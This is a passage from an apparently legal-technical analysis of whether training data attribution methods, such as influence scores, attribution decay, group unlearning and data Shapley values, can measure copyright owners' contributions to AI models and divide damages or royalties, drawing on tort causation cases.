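gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds,

where the negative log-odds is −log[p/(1 − p)]. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its log-odds gradient, while a token predicted with 50% confidence keeps half. The better the model has learned a fact, the less the tokens that state it count.

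The proposed fix is to use the log-odds gradient and average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the simplest gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top 10 tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the combination added 35 to 72 percentage points.

They also tested the fix by retraining on an existing benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that standard TRAK ranked highest lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 8%, while removing those that TRAK ranked highest with log-odds lowered it by 40%. For EK-FAC, using log-odds and keeping only the top tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Most of the benefit came from log-odds, and keeping only the top tokens made little difference there.

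The fix makes attribution better at finding sources but no better suited to dividing money. A score that ignores most of a document and uses a different loss no longer estimates how much the original loss would change without that document. Yu and colleagues also tested only one-token answers, and an expert has no obvious way to decide how many tokens of a novel to keep. The researchers advise caution in using existing methods for copyright and for assigning credit.

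A method can have low recall and still score documents correctly. When 50 documents state the same fact, deleting one may not change the model's output, and a leave-one-out score near zero would then be correct. The recall test measures whether a method finds documents that state a fact, not how much each document contributed to the output.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, make a similar distinction, calling causal influence a complementary question to where a fact came from. They trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and tested how well search methods could find the article behind each answer. They included decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed to answer the question. The best of eleven existing methods put a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a new method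 trained for the task did so 52.2% of the time.

### What the influential sentences had in common with the test

Sindlinger and colleagues combined planted evidence with retraining. They picked a fact or a feature of language, found every sentence they could that contained it, and trained one model with those sentences and another without them. For the test questions that only the full model got right, they checked whether its influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. Their models had the same design as GPT-2 and were trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Training from scratch makes the study more relevant to a chatbot's main training than tests of fine-tuning are.

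Removing the sentences usually had a clear effect on grammar. The largest model chose the correct sentence in 86% of pairs that tested words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. The model trained without such sentences scored 54%, close to guessing. The effect on facts was small. When the researchers removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, accuracy fell by only about three percentage points in the models trained on Wikipedia. The models could evidently learn many facts from indirect evidence.

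| Feature tested | Share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained it, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few..." and similar phrases | Up to 86% |
| Word order in certain questions, and words such as "anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a mixed collection of texts | Up to 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

These figures come from the largest models and from comparing scores for a correct and an incorrect version of each sentence. Word matching found sentences with "himself" and "herself" perfectly, but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

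Most of the other high-scoring sentences for the grammar examples were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", "the boy hurt his knee" could help because it also links "boy" to a masculine word. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both halves. About 22% had no verb, such as a bare place name and date. Sindlinger and colleagues blame these verbless entries on normalization, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

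The scores for sentences that mention only Paris may be mistaken, in which case a royalty based on them would pay the wrong people. Or the model may have learned from those sentences, in which case the scores are right and our intuition about where facts come from is wrong. Removing the direct evidence had little effect, which supports the second explanation for many facts. The scores for verbless fragments look more like mistakes, and a publisher of short texts could profit from them.

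The study used only one training run for each condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence scores could lead to unfair compensation.

### From small models to a commercial chatbot

One of the Daubert factors is a method's known or potential error rate. An expert can report a linear datamodeling score (LDS), the effect of removing top-ranked data, and how much the scores vary between runs for a model the size of GPT-2, but she has none of these for a commercial chatbot. If one pass over the chatbot's full training data costs $1 million, an LDS based on 400 retrainings, each on half the data, would cost more than $200 million.

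Researchers already use substitutes for retraining tests on much smaller models. Li and colleagues considered the LDS infeasible for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Instead, they trained each model for one more step on the examples their method ranked highest and checked whether the target answer became more likely. This tests the effect of training on the data again, while a court wants to know what would have happened if the model had never been trained on it. Li and colleagues leave validation at the scale of full training to future work.

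In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) make the best case for relying on small models. They trained language models of different sizes on ten different datasets and measured their losses on six tests. Datasets that gave a model with 57 million parameters a low loss generally did the same for one with 760 million, which used 175 times as much computation. This often held even when the small model did no better than guessing. They also computed attribution scores on small image classifiers and used the scores to predict how large classifiers would behave. On one task, using a classifier 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19.

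If the ratio of 175 held for larger models, testing would become practical for a developer. Vary and colleagues found that correcting for statistical bias made 32 subsets work as well as 96 on an image task, and that two runs per subset were enough to correct for chance. That makes 64 training runs. If each took 1/175 of the computation needed to train the chatbot, all 64 together would take less than half as much as training it once.

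However, Khaddaj and colleagues compared entire datasets, such as Wikipedia and other large sources, and the differences between those are much larger than the presence or absence of 400 novels. Even if small and large models agree about which dataset is better, that doesn't show that they learn the same amount from one publisher. The relationship also weakened at a ratio of 370, where the smallest models poorly predicted the large models' results on two of the six tests. The largest language model in the study had 760 million parameters, so the study can't show whether the pattern continues for much larger models.

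Sindlinger and colleagues found that influence scores identified sentences with "himself" and "herself" much more reliably in models trained on less text. A method's accuracy can therefore change with the amount of training, and more training won't necessarily improve it. Even the encouraging result for image classifiers shows only that the small models did almost as well as the large one on a task where none of them did well.

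The objection is stronger for now. Small-scale tests can support testimony that a method measures a real effect, and perhaps that one large group of works mattered more than another. They don't provide an error rate for the score given to one catalog in a commercial chatbot. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) mention dividing music royalties as a possible use of attribution, but write that current methods aren't reliable or robust enough for real-world adoption.

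An expert can narrow the gap by testing the kind of claim she intends to make. She could take 30 groups of books from outside the lawsuit, each about as large as the publisher's catalog, and train small models with and without each group, using enough runs to separate the effect of the books from chance. She would then compare the measured effects with the groups' total scores, in both size and rank order. If the scores were within a factor of two of the measured effects for 27 of the 30 groups, she could report an error rate that a judge would understand. She should then repeat the test at two or three model sizes. If the errors stayed about the same at each size, she would have a reason to extrapolate to the chatbot, but if they increased with size, the judge would have good grounds to exclude her figure.

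## Outputs that would be the same without any one work

An attribution score can be accurate and still be close to zero for every work in the training data. This happens when the model could learn from other works whatever it learns from any one of them. The leave-one-out effect, which is the effect of removing one owner's works, is then tiny for each owner, even though the model could not exist if all the owners' works were removed.

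In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), Dai and Gifford found that as an image generator's training data grows, its outputs come closer to what they would have been without any one work. They call this trend attribution decay. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

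### An image generator with parts that switch off

Removing each of 162,770 pictures in turn would ordinarily take 162,770 training runs. Dai and Gifford avoided this by building each generator as an ensemble of separate diffusion models, each trained on only part of the data, and averaging their predictions. To remove a picture, they switched off every model that had trained on it.

If an ensemble has four members and each picture is used to train exactly two of them, there are six possible pairs, so six pictures can each have a different pair. To remove the picture used to train members 1 and 2, the researchers switch those two off. Members 3 and 4 were not trained on it, and every other picture was used to train at least one of them. With 20 members and each picture used to train ten, there are 184,756 combinations, enough to give each picture in the study's largest dataset a different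 one.

The researchers generate a picture y with the full ensemble. They then generate it again without each unit i of training data, using the same random noise and the same prompt, and call the results yᵢ. The counterfactual radius is the largest distance d between the original and any of the alternatives:

CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, yᵢ).

A small radius means that no single unit made much difference to the picture. Dai and Gifford mainly used two measures of distance, one that compares pixels and one that uses a program called OpenCLIP to compare what the pictures depict.

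They trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections and generated 25 to 100 pictures with each. The average radius fell as the training set grew, following an inverse power law, so every tenfold increase in data shrank the radius by the same factor. The law fit well for pixels (R² = 0.85) and less well for meaning (R² = 0.59).

A unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, all the images of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. The radius fell in each case. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing all of Campin's work changed the picture a lot. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, and removing all of Jones's work hardly changed it.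 The artist result matters most to a copyright court, but it has the least support because it rests on only two ensembles.

Switching off members leaves a smaller ensemble, which could change the picture even if the missing data did not matter. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test with 1,282 ordinary models. Two trained on full sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, and each of the others on one of those sets with one image missing. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This could be only because one image is a smaller fraction of a larger dataset, so they also divided the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, about 1% of the data at every size. The radius still fell as the set grew from 256 to 8,192 images.

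A small radius still allows some change in a picture. To look for pictures that did not change at all, the researchers trained an ensemble on digits in pure black and white. Of the 3,731 pictures it generated, 14 were identical in every pixel whichever unit the researchers removed. Whether the others count as "unattributable" depends on how small a change one is willing to ignore.

Attribution decay also makes similarity search less reliable. Dai and Gifford attributed each generated picture to the training image it most resembled, removed that image's unit, and generated the picture again. If the new picture still most resembled the removed image, the attribution must have been wrong. Some attributions change by chance, so Dai and Gifford calculated the false attribution rate by dividing the share that stayed the same by the share that stayed the same when they removed a random unit. If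 those shares were 60% and 80%, the rate would be 75%. The rate rose with the amount of training data.

### From small image generators to chatbots

Dai and Gifford conclude that attributing an output to one unit is practically impossible for today's diffusion models. They extrapolate from training sets of at most 162,770 images, while some commercial generators trained on about a billion. The trend may well continue at that scale, but nobody has measured it. Their method also works only on a model built as an ensemble, so an expert can't use it to switch off part of an existing commercial model.

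There are exceptions even at large scale. Dai and Gifford note that commercial-scale generators produce near-identical copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million. They suggest that a company could generate pictures until it gets one with a small enough radius. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford says companies need to adopt such methods if they want to claim that their outputs aren't derived from individual works. A company that did so would have evidence about the outputs it screened, but not about those it had already sold.

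According to MIT, the question is still open for large language models. Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy in the data causes the decay, in which case other kinds of model should show it too. The removal experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues partly support this. Their models mostly kept the facts but often lost the grammatical patterns, so some of what a language model learns may depend on a fairly small group of sources. The counterfactual radius may also be hard to interpret for text. If removing a novel changes one early word in an answer, every later word can change too, and the radius would be large even though the novel hardly mattered.

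A theoretical model suggests which owners might escape the decay. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes that an output should count as infringing a work if the generator could not have produced it without that work. Suppose works are points on a line and a generator can produce anything between two works it trained on. With works at 1, 3, 4 and 9, it can produce anything from 1 to 9. Without the work at 9, it could produce only outputs from 1 to 4, so every output above 4 depends on that work. Similarly, outputs below 3 depend on the work at 1. Only outputs from 3 to 4 depend on no single work.

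Liang and Lu prove that as the number of works grows, the share of outputs that depend on any one work shrinks toward zero, provided very unusual works are rare enough. If very unusual works keep appearing, some outputs may always depend on one of them. Under their rule, an author with an unusual style could therefore still have a claim when a conventional thriller writer would not.

Under this rule, an author can lose most of a claim because someone else copied the author's style. If an imitator publishes a work at 8, outputs between 4 and 8 no longer depend on the author at 9. A developer could get the same result by adding AI-written imitations to the training data. The rule would also require a change in the law, because copyright does not currently protect style.

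### When every source would have been enough

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. The test gives a strange result when there are more causes than were needed to produce the harm. Suppose a model learns to write convincing westerns once it has trained on about 100 of them, and a developer copied 300, 20 from each of 15 publishers. Without any one publisher's books, the model would still have 280, which is more than enough. If each publisher sued alone, a court applying the but-for test would find that no publisher's books had contributed to the model's westerns, even though the model could not have written convincing ones if it had trained on none of the 300.

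Tort law, which covers most civil wrongs, has several answers to this problem, one of which is to ask whether the defendant's act was a substantial factor in the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire that a railway engine had started merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The railway could not escape liability by arguing that the other fire would have burned the property anyway. This approach could help a publisher with 20 of the 300 westerns. It helps much less when the work is one novel among a million, because the developer will say that so small a contribution isn't substantial.

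The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test is more precise. The law professor Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Any 100 of the 300 westerns are enough to teach the model, but 99 are not, so each western is a necessary element of some sufficient set and all 300 count as causes. But the test determines only whether a work is a cause. A court that has to divide money also needs each work's share, which a method such as the data Shapley value can supply.

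The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in a criminal case, *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Thousands of people had possessed images of a woman's sexual abuse as a child. She asked one of them, Doyle Paroline, to pay all of her losses, close to $3.4 million. The Court accepted that nobody could prove her losses would have been smaller without him, since thousands of others would still have seen the images. The Department of Justice argued in its *Supplemental Brief for the United States* that tort law accepts aggregate causation, which treats each contributor to a combined harm as a cause. The Court drew both analogies to and distinctions from the American Law Institute's summary of tort law on this point (American Law Institute, *The Institute in the Courts*, 2017). It refused to award either nothing or the whole sum. It told judges to order an amount that fits the defendant's "relative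 role in the causal process" (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS*, 2014).

That principle suits training data better than the but-for test because it allows a small award for a small contribution. But in *Paroline* the Court was interpreting a statute that made restitution mandatory, and it did not supply a formula.

Market share liability does come with a formula, under which each producer pays in proportion to its share of the market. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her tumor on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. Arizona State University's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)* explains that the Supreme Court of California adapted a rule from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters both fired carelessly toward the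 plaintiff and one hit him in the eye. That rule made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. The *Sindell* court thought it unfair to apply this rule unchanged to a handful of companies out of 200, since the one that made the pills might not be in the case, so it divided liability by market share. A company can still escape liability by proving that it could not have made the pills, as one did by showing that it had not made DES until after the plaintiff was born.

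*Sindell* addressed a different problem, in which one company had made the pills but nobody knew which. With the westerns, a court can know exactly what the developer copied and still find that no single publisher's books were necessary. The *Sindell* formula may still be useful. If the 300 westerns are interchangeable, dividing their combined value by the number of books is reasonable for the same reason that dividing liability by sales was reasonable for identical pills. The division becomes less fair the more the books differ, but an expert also has the best chance of measuring a book's individual effect when the book is distinctive.

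These tort cases involve many possible wrongdoers and one victim, whereas a training data case has one developer and many owners. This difference helps the owners if the developer copied all 300 westerns unlawfully, because its defense would be that it had also infringed 280 other books. The defense is much better if the other 280 were licensed or out of copyright, because the developer could then have built the same model lawfully. An expert should find out which situation applies before presenting a score of zero.

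Courts have used related ideas in intellectual property cases. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine had printed parts of Gerald Ford's memoirs before the book was published. The Supreme Court said that once a copyright owner shows a reasonable probability that the infringement caused a loss, the infringer must show that the loss would have happened anyway. This moves the burden of proof, as *Summers* did, but keeps the but-for test, so a developer could try to meet the burden with evidence of attribution decay. In *State Industries v. Mor-Flo* (1989), the Federal Circuit let the owner of a water heater patent recover lost profits on 40% of the infringer's sales because the owner had 40% of the market. The court used market share to estimate how many of those sales the owner would have made without the infringement, which is still a but-for question. Neither case deals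 with many sources that would each have been enough to cause the loss.

### Whether an unattributable output disproves access

Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". Access matters because copyright owners can seldom observe the copying itself. If they have no direct evidence, such as an admission, the Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction—Copyright* allows them to show indirectly that the defendant copied, with evidence that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. The argument from unattributability is that a model that would have produced the same picture without training on a work is in the same position as an artist who never saw the work.

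The argument is wrong about what access means. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, jurors look for a "reasonable opportunity" to view, read, hear or copy the work before the defendant's work was created. A developer with a novel in its training set had a copy of it, which is more than an opportunity. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann call a work's presence in the training set powerful evidence of access.

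The computer scientists Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak had made a similar argument in proposing a standard called near access-freeness. A model meets it if none of its outputs is much more likely than it would be from a model that never trained on a given work. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann had replied that a copier cannot defend itself by proving that it would otherwise have copied the same thing elsewhere. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees that the defense fails and calls access "a red herring" in this debate. He also proves that a model can meet the standard and still let users reproduce training works word for word, because the standard applies to each prompt separately and a user can send many.

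A counterfactual test is more relevant to whether a similarity came from copying at all. Two photographs of Grand Central Station at midday may look alike because both are accurate. If a generator trained without the plaintiff's photograph still produces the same picture of the station, that is some evidence that the resemblance came from the building or from other photographs.

Even that evidence can mislead when the training data contains duplicates. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann cite research that found some examples repeated more than 60,000 times in datasets whose makers had supposedly removed duplicates. Deleting one of 60,000 copies of a photograph would change nothing, so the most widely copied work could appear to have had no effect. A fair test would remove every copy and near copy of the work, along with other works that borrowed from it, but finding them all is difficult.

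Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that attribution, if it worked, would reliably distinguish copying from coincidence. He thinks that Dai and Gifford give reason to expect it to fail for "interesting models", and that courts and technologists will therefore have to assess copying by other methods. His article with Lee and Cooper describes several. Two identical files are strong evidence of copying, because separate scans of the same page almost never match bit for bit. Logs can show whether a user supplied the protected text in a prompt. A developer can also document its whole process, as the Bee Gees did in *Selle v. Gibb* (1984) with a tape of themselves composing "How Deep Is Your Love".

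When the training records are missing, a statistical test may help. Saha, Huang and colleagues, in *The Access–Similarity Lens*, define access as training on the work's protected expression. They imagine a plaintiff who receives a model and must say whether it trained on that expression. A convincing test would often detect such training and rarely make false accusations. If no test could do both, they would count that as evidence for the developer. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about what a developer did, but a training log that lists the novel should settle whether the model trained on it.

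The argument about access also concerns only the model's outputs. Most of the pending suits make a separate claim that copying works into a dataset and training on them is infringement. Direct infringement requires no intent, so a developer that copied 300 westerns cannot defend the copying by showing that it needed only 100, and its defense is fair use. Attribution decay is more useful to the developer later, when the court considers whether its profits have a causal link to the infringement.

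### Removing a whole group

Dai and Gifford say that their results don't rule out attribution to larger groups of works. Every output trivially depends on the whole training set. But Dai and Gifford saw decay even when they removed all of one artist's works, so a useful group may have to be larger than that.

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, estimate the effect of removing a whole group from an image generator. They start with the finished model and apply unlearning, a short period of extra training that makes it behave as if it had never seen the group. They then compare how well the two models explain a given picture, using a quantity called the ELBO, which is a lower limit on the logarithm of the probability the model gives the picture. The score for group k is

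ELBO(full model) − ELBO(model that unlearned k).

A high score means that the picture became much less likely once the model had unlearned the group.

They first tested GUDA on ten groups of objects, such as airplanes and cats, and compared the results with models retrained without each group. For 2,048 generated pictures, GUDA and retraining agreed on the most influential group 72.7% of the time. Similarity search agreed with retraining 66.2% of the time, and TRAK, with its scores added up by group, 11.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. DAS, a newer gradient method, reached 71.6%, so GUDA's advantage over it is mainly speed. GUDA took about two hours, DAS 35 and retraining 208.

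The second test, on 16 artistic styles, is closer to a copyright case, and the results were worse. GUDA agreed with retraining on the most influential style 45.6% of the time, compared with 33.8% for similarity search and about 6% for guessing. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on 60 styles, and then again without one of them. This retraining was also limited, because every version kept whatever Stable Diffusion had learned about the omitted style in its original training. The test therefore can't show what the generator would have been like if it had never seen the style.

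An expert could use group removal to estimate what all 300 westerns contributed together, which avoids the absurd result that the 15 publishers contributed nothing. The works in a class action are a natural group to remove, because the court needs a total for the class before it divides the money among the members. If the developer also has licensed westerns, the measured effect would be smaller, because the model could still learn from those. The smaller estimate is correct if the developer would have had the licensed books anyway.

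The expert still has to choose the group, and the choice can change the answer. A publisher would prefer to remove all westerns and claim a share of a large effect, while the developer would prefer to remove only that publisher's 20 westerns. Murata and colleagues require groups that don't overlap, so their method can't yet handle a book that is both a western and a romance. Their tests, like the LDS, check only how the effects rank, not how large they are.

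### Works the model can reproduce

Despite this uncertainty, an owner can still prove copying when the model has memorized a work. If someone can extract a long passage, a counterfactual is hardly necessary. Suppose a model trained without the novel would give each correct next token a 20% chance. Its chance of producing 100 correct tokens in a row would be about 1 in 10⁷⁰. The passage may have reached the model through a pirated copy or a fan site, but copying from either is still copying the novel.

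Lemley and Cooper treat extraction as evidence that the model's weights encode the work in some form. It is less clear whether the model is then legally a copy of the work. They expect US courts to decide that a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they find that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

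Foreign courts have reached different results on different models. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. US judges have rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work simply because it was trained on copyrighted works, but according to Lemley and Cooper, they have not yet had to decide whether a model that memorized a work is a copy of it.

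Whether the model contains a copy of the novel also matters for an award of profits, because a copy inside the model has a closer link to revenue than one made only during training. The developer will reply that hardly any customers ask for the novel. An expert can help resolve this by measuring how often ordinary prompts produce long passages from it and how much effort it takes to extract them.

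Extraction and leave-one-out scores can conflict for the same work. Duplicates make memorization more likely, but deleting one of many copies barely changes the model. An expert could therefore extract a famous poem word for word and find that the publisher's own file has a score near zero. Dai and Gifford suggest that removing duplicates before training may reduce memorization and make the remaining works easier to attribute.

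## Turning scores into shares of money

In the example of the 300 westerns, removing any one publisher's books changes nothing, but the model could not write westerns if all 300 were removed. A judge who decides that all 15 publishers should share the proceeds needs a percentage for each. The obvious method is to divide each publisher's attribution score by the total of all the scores. Here every score is zero, so the method would divide zero by zero. It has problems even when the scores are larger.

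Suppose three owners have scores of 3, 2 and −4. Dividing each score by the total of 1 gives them 300%, 200% and −400% of the money. The third owner would have to pay the other two, which no court would order. The expert could set the negative score to zero, which gives 60%, 40% and 0%, but that rule would be her own choice rather than a measurement.

The scores also measure loss rather than revenue, and loss may not track what the model produces. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) notes that a change in an image generator's loss does not necessarily mean a change in the picture. It instead measures the change in the generator's denoising predictions, which is more closely related to the picture but not to revenue.

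### The data Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group produces together. Applied to training data, it works as follows. Put the works in a random order, add them to the training data one at a time, and credit each work with the increase in value when it arrives. A work's data Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

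Here n is the number of works, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on the set of works S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out work i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the works in S come before i, and the second is the value i adds to S.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of all the works together.
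- Symmetry: two works that add the same amount to every set receive the same share.
- Dummy: a work that adds a fixed amount to every set receives that amount, so a work that never adds anything receives nothing.
- Linearity: if the total value is the sum of two kinds of value, such as revenue from stories and from summaries, each work's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

Suppose A and B are near-duplicates and C is distinct. A model trained on A, B or both is worth 60. A model trained on C alone is worth 40, and one trained on C plus A or B is worth 100.

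| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **30** | **30** | **40** |
| **Leave-one-out effect** | **0** | **0** | **40** |

The leave-one-out effects leave 60 of the 100 unassigned. If the expert rescaled them to add up to 100%, C's owner would get all the money. The Shapley values divide the whole 100 and give A and B equal credit for what either could have supplied.

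Equal credit can be the wrong legal result. If B is a pirated copy of A, symmetry still gives B half of the 60, although all of it should go to A's owner. If B is out of copyright, the developer could have used it for free, so an expert would include B in every model she compares, and A would add nothing. The formula doesn't account for ownership or copyright status, so someone has to settle both for each work first.

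The Shapley formula also averages over models that nobody built, while a court applying the but-for test compares the real model with one alternative. An expert who offers Shapley values therefore needs a legal reason for averaging. *Paroline* might supply one by analogy, because the Supreme Court there told judges to consider a defendant's relative role in causing the harm.

### Choosing the measure of value and the contributors

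The shares depend on v, which the expert has to choose. Suppose customers will pay for the chatbot only if it has learned the material in C and the material in A or B. A model trained on C and at least one of A and B is still worth 100, but a model trained on any other combination is worth nothing. Adding C raises the value from 0 to 100 in four of the six orders, so C's Shapley value is 66.7, and A and B get 16.7 each. C's share has risen from 40% to 67%, although the works, the finished model and the total are the same as before.

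The shares also depend on how the expert groups the books. If one publisher owns both A and B and the expert counts it as a single contributor, the publisher and C's owner each need the other, so they get 50 each. If the expert counted A and B separately, the publisher would get 33.3 in total.

Under the original values, this publisher would get 60 either way, but an owner could gain by adding copies. If A's owner submits a second near-copy under another company's name, the three near-duplicates get 20 each. A's owner now collects 40 instead of 30, and B's owner drops to 20. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) warn in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* that owners could raise their shares by merging, splitting or copying data. Counting each owner once prevents the simplest version of this, if the court can tell who owns what.

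### What it costs to compute

An exact Shapley value requires a model for every combination of contributors. Three works form eight combinations, including the empty one. Twenty owners form more than a million, and 400 novels form more than 10¹²⁰.

Sampling some of the orders at random gives an approximation. For the 15 publishers of westerns, 200 random orders would take up to 3,000 training runs, compared with 16 for the leave-one-out effects. Chance differences between training runs add further error. Wang and colleagues expect the shares of very small sources to be noisy, and think the method works best when a few owners each hold enough data to affect the model noticeably.

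An expert can't avoid the computation by putting influence scores into Shapley's formula. If she predicts a group's value by adding up its members' scores, each work adds the same amount whatever order the works are added in, so its Shapley value equals its original score. Near-duplicates with scores of zero would still get zero.

In-Run Data Shapley avoids retraining by dividing the credit for each training step among the examples in that step and adding up the results over a single run. This takes much less compute, but it no longer averages over models trained on different data. If two examples overlap and the model trains on one long before the other, the earlier one can get most of the credit for what they have in common.

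### Shapley royalties for pictures and text

Wang and colleagues propose paying owners each time a customer generates something. For an output x, they define the value of a set of owners' data as the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on it would produce x:

v(S) = log p_S(x).

Under this method, an owner's share is their Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' values, with negative values counted as zero. If the owners' part of the price is $1 and an owner's share is 30%, that owner gets 30 cents.

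In their main experiment, the owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The researchers trained an image generator on other artists' work, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four. Each artist had the largest share for his own paintings and for generated pictures in his style. When a prompt asked for a blend of styles, the shares reflected the artists in the blend.

They also fine-tuned a small language model on combinations of five collections of text. For a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest Shapley value, and a collection of full medical articles also had a high one. Proceedings of the European Parliament, much of which is not in English, had a negative value. For a set of mathematics problems, every collection except Wikipedia had a very low or negative value. Under the proposed rule, Wikipedia would probably receive most of the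 royalty for those problems.

A test with logos shows a weakness of the rule. The owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and the researchers asked for logos for Coca-Cola and DHL. The four shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. But the four brands would divide the full royalty for a logo that had no direct connection to their designs. Dividing by the total hides whether the total was large or close to zero, and a court would need to know that before deciding whether to award anything.

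The researchers also acknowledge that the log-probability is a substitute for the unknown revenue that each combination of owners' data would have earned. Once they convert the Shapley values into percentages, the efficiency axiom loses its meaning, because the percentages would add up to 100% under any method.

The proposal also needs a rule for how much the developer keeps. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the developer as another contributor and assuming that no combination of data has any value without it. In the example with A, B and C, the developer would get 60 of the 100, C's owner 20, and the owners of A and B 10 each. This at least addresses factor 13 of the *Georgia-Pacific* list, which ordinary attribution scores leave out. But the 60 comes from the assumption that the developer is indispensable, not from evidence about its engineering. If the engineers and the hardware supplier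 counted as two indispensable contributors, C's owner would get only 13.3.

### A royalty for generated music

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system based on YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted music in uploaded videos and directs the videos' revenue to its owners. A generated song contains no recording to match, so the system would use attribution instead. The platform would estimate how much less likely the model would be to produce the song if it had not trained on a given piece. It would multiply that score by how much people streamed or licensed the generated song.

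Because the score uses log-probabilities, a passage's score is the sum of its notes' scores. So if a filmmaker licenses only the chorus of a generated song, the platform can add up the scores for just the notes in the chorus.

The tests used two models that write music as notes rather than sound. Scores from TRAK and LoGra had rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 with the results of retraining on subsets of the data. Three automated measures of musical similarity, tested on one of the models, had correlations below 0.07. Some pieces sounded little like the generated music but had high attribution scores, and removing them from the training data made the model noticeably less likely to produce that music. A royalty based on resemblance would pay the owners of those pieces little or nothing.

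The platform also needs a payout rule to turn the scores into payments. Deng and colleagues simulated three rules using the same scores for 28,000 training pieces and 500 generated pieces. For each generated piece, every rule paid only the K highest-scoring training pieces. The first rule paid them equally, and the second paid them in proportion to their scores. The last rule paid them by rank, so the second-ranked piece got half as much as the top-ranked piece, the third-ranked piece got one-third as much, and so on.

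| Payout rule | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59.6% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Proportional to score | 59.6% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| By rank | 59.6% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% |

Each figure is the share of all royalties that went to the best-paid 1% of training pieces. With K at 500, that share was about four times as large under payment by rank as under equal payment. Deng and colleagues see the payout rule as a way for a platform to choose how unequal payments should be. A platform and its licensors can make that choice, but an expert in court would have to explain why only one of the table's twelve cells measures what a plaintiff's music contributed.

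Paying song by song also assumes that the scores depend on which song was generated. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned four music generators, produced 480 pieces with each, and scored the training data with six attribution methods and three variants of one of them. They split each score into a part common to all 480 pieces, a part shared by similar pieces and a part specific to one piece. The common part made up between about 1% and 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the method and model. To the extent that the common part matters, money would go to the same recordings whether a customer asked for folk or heavy metal.

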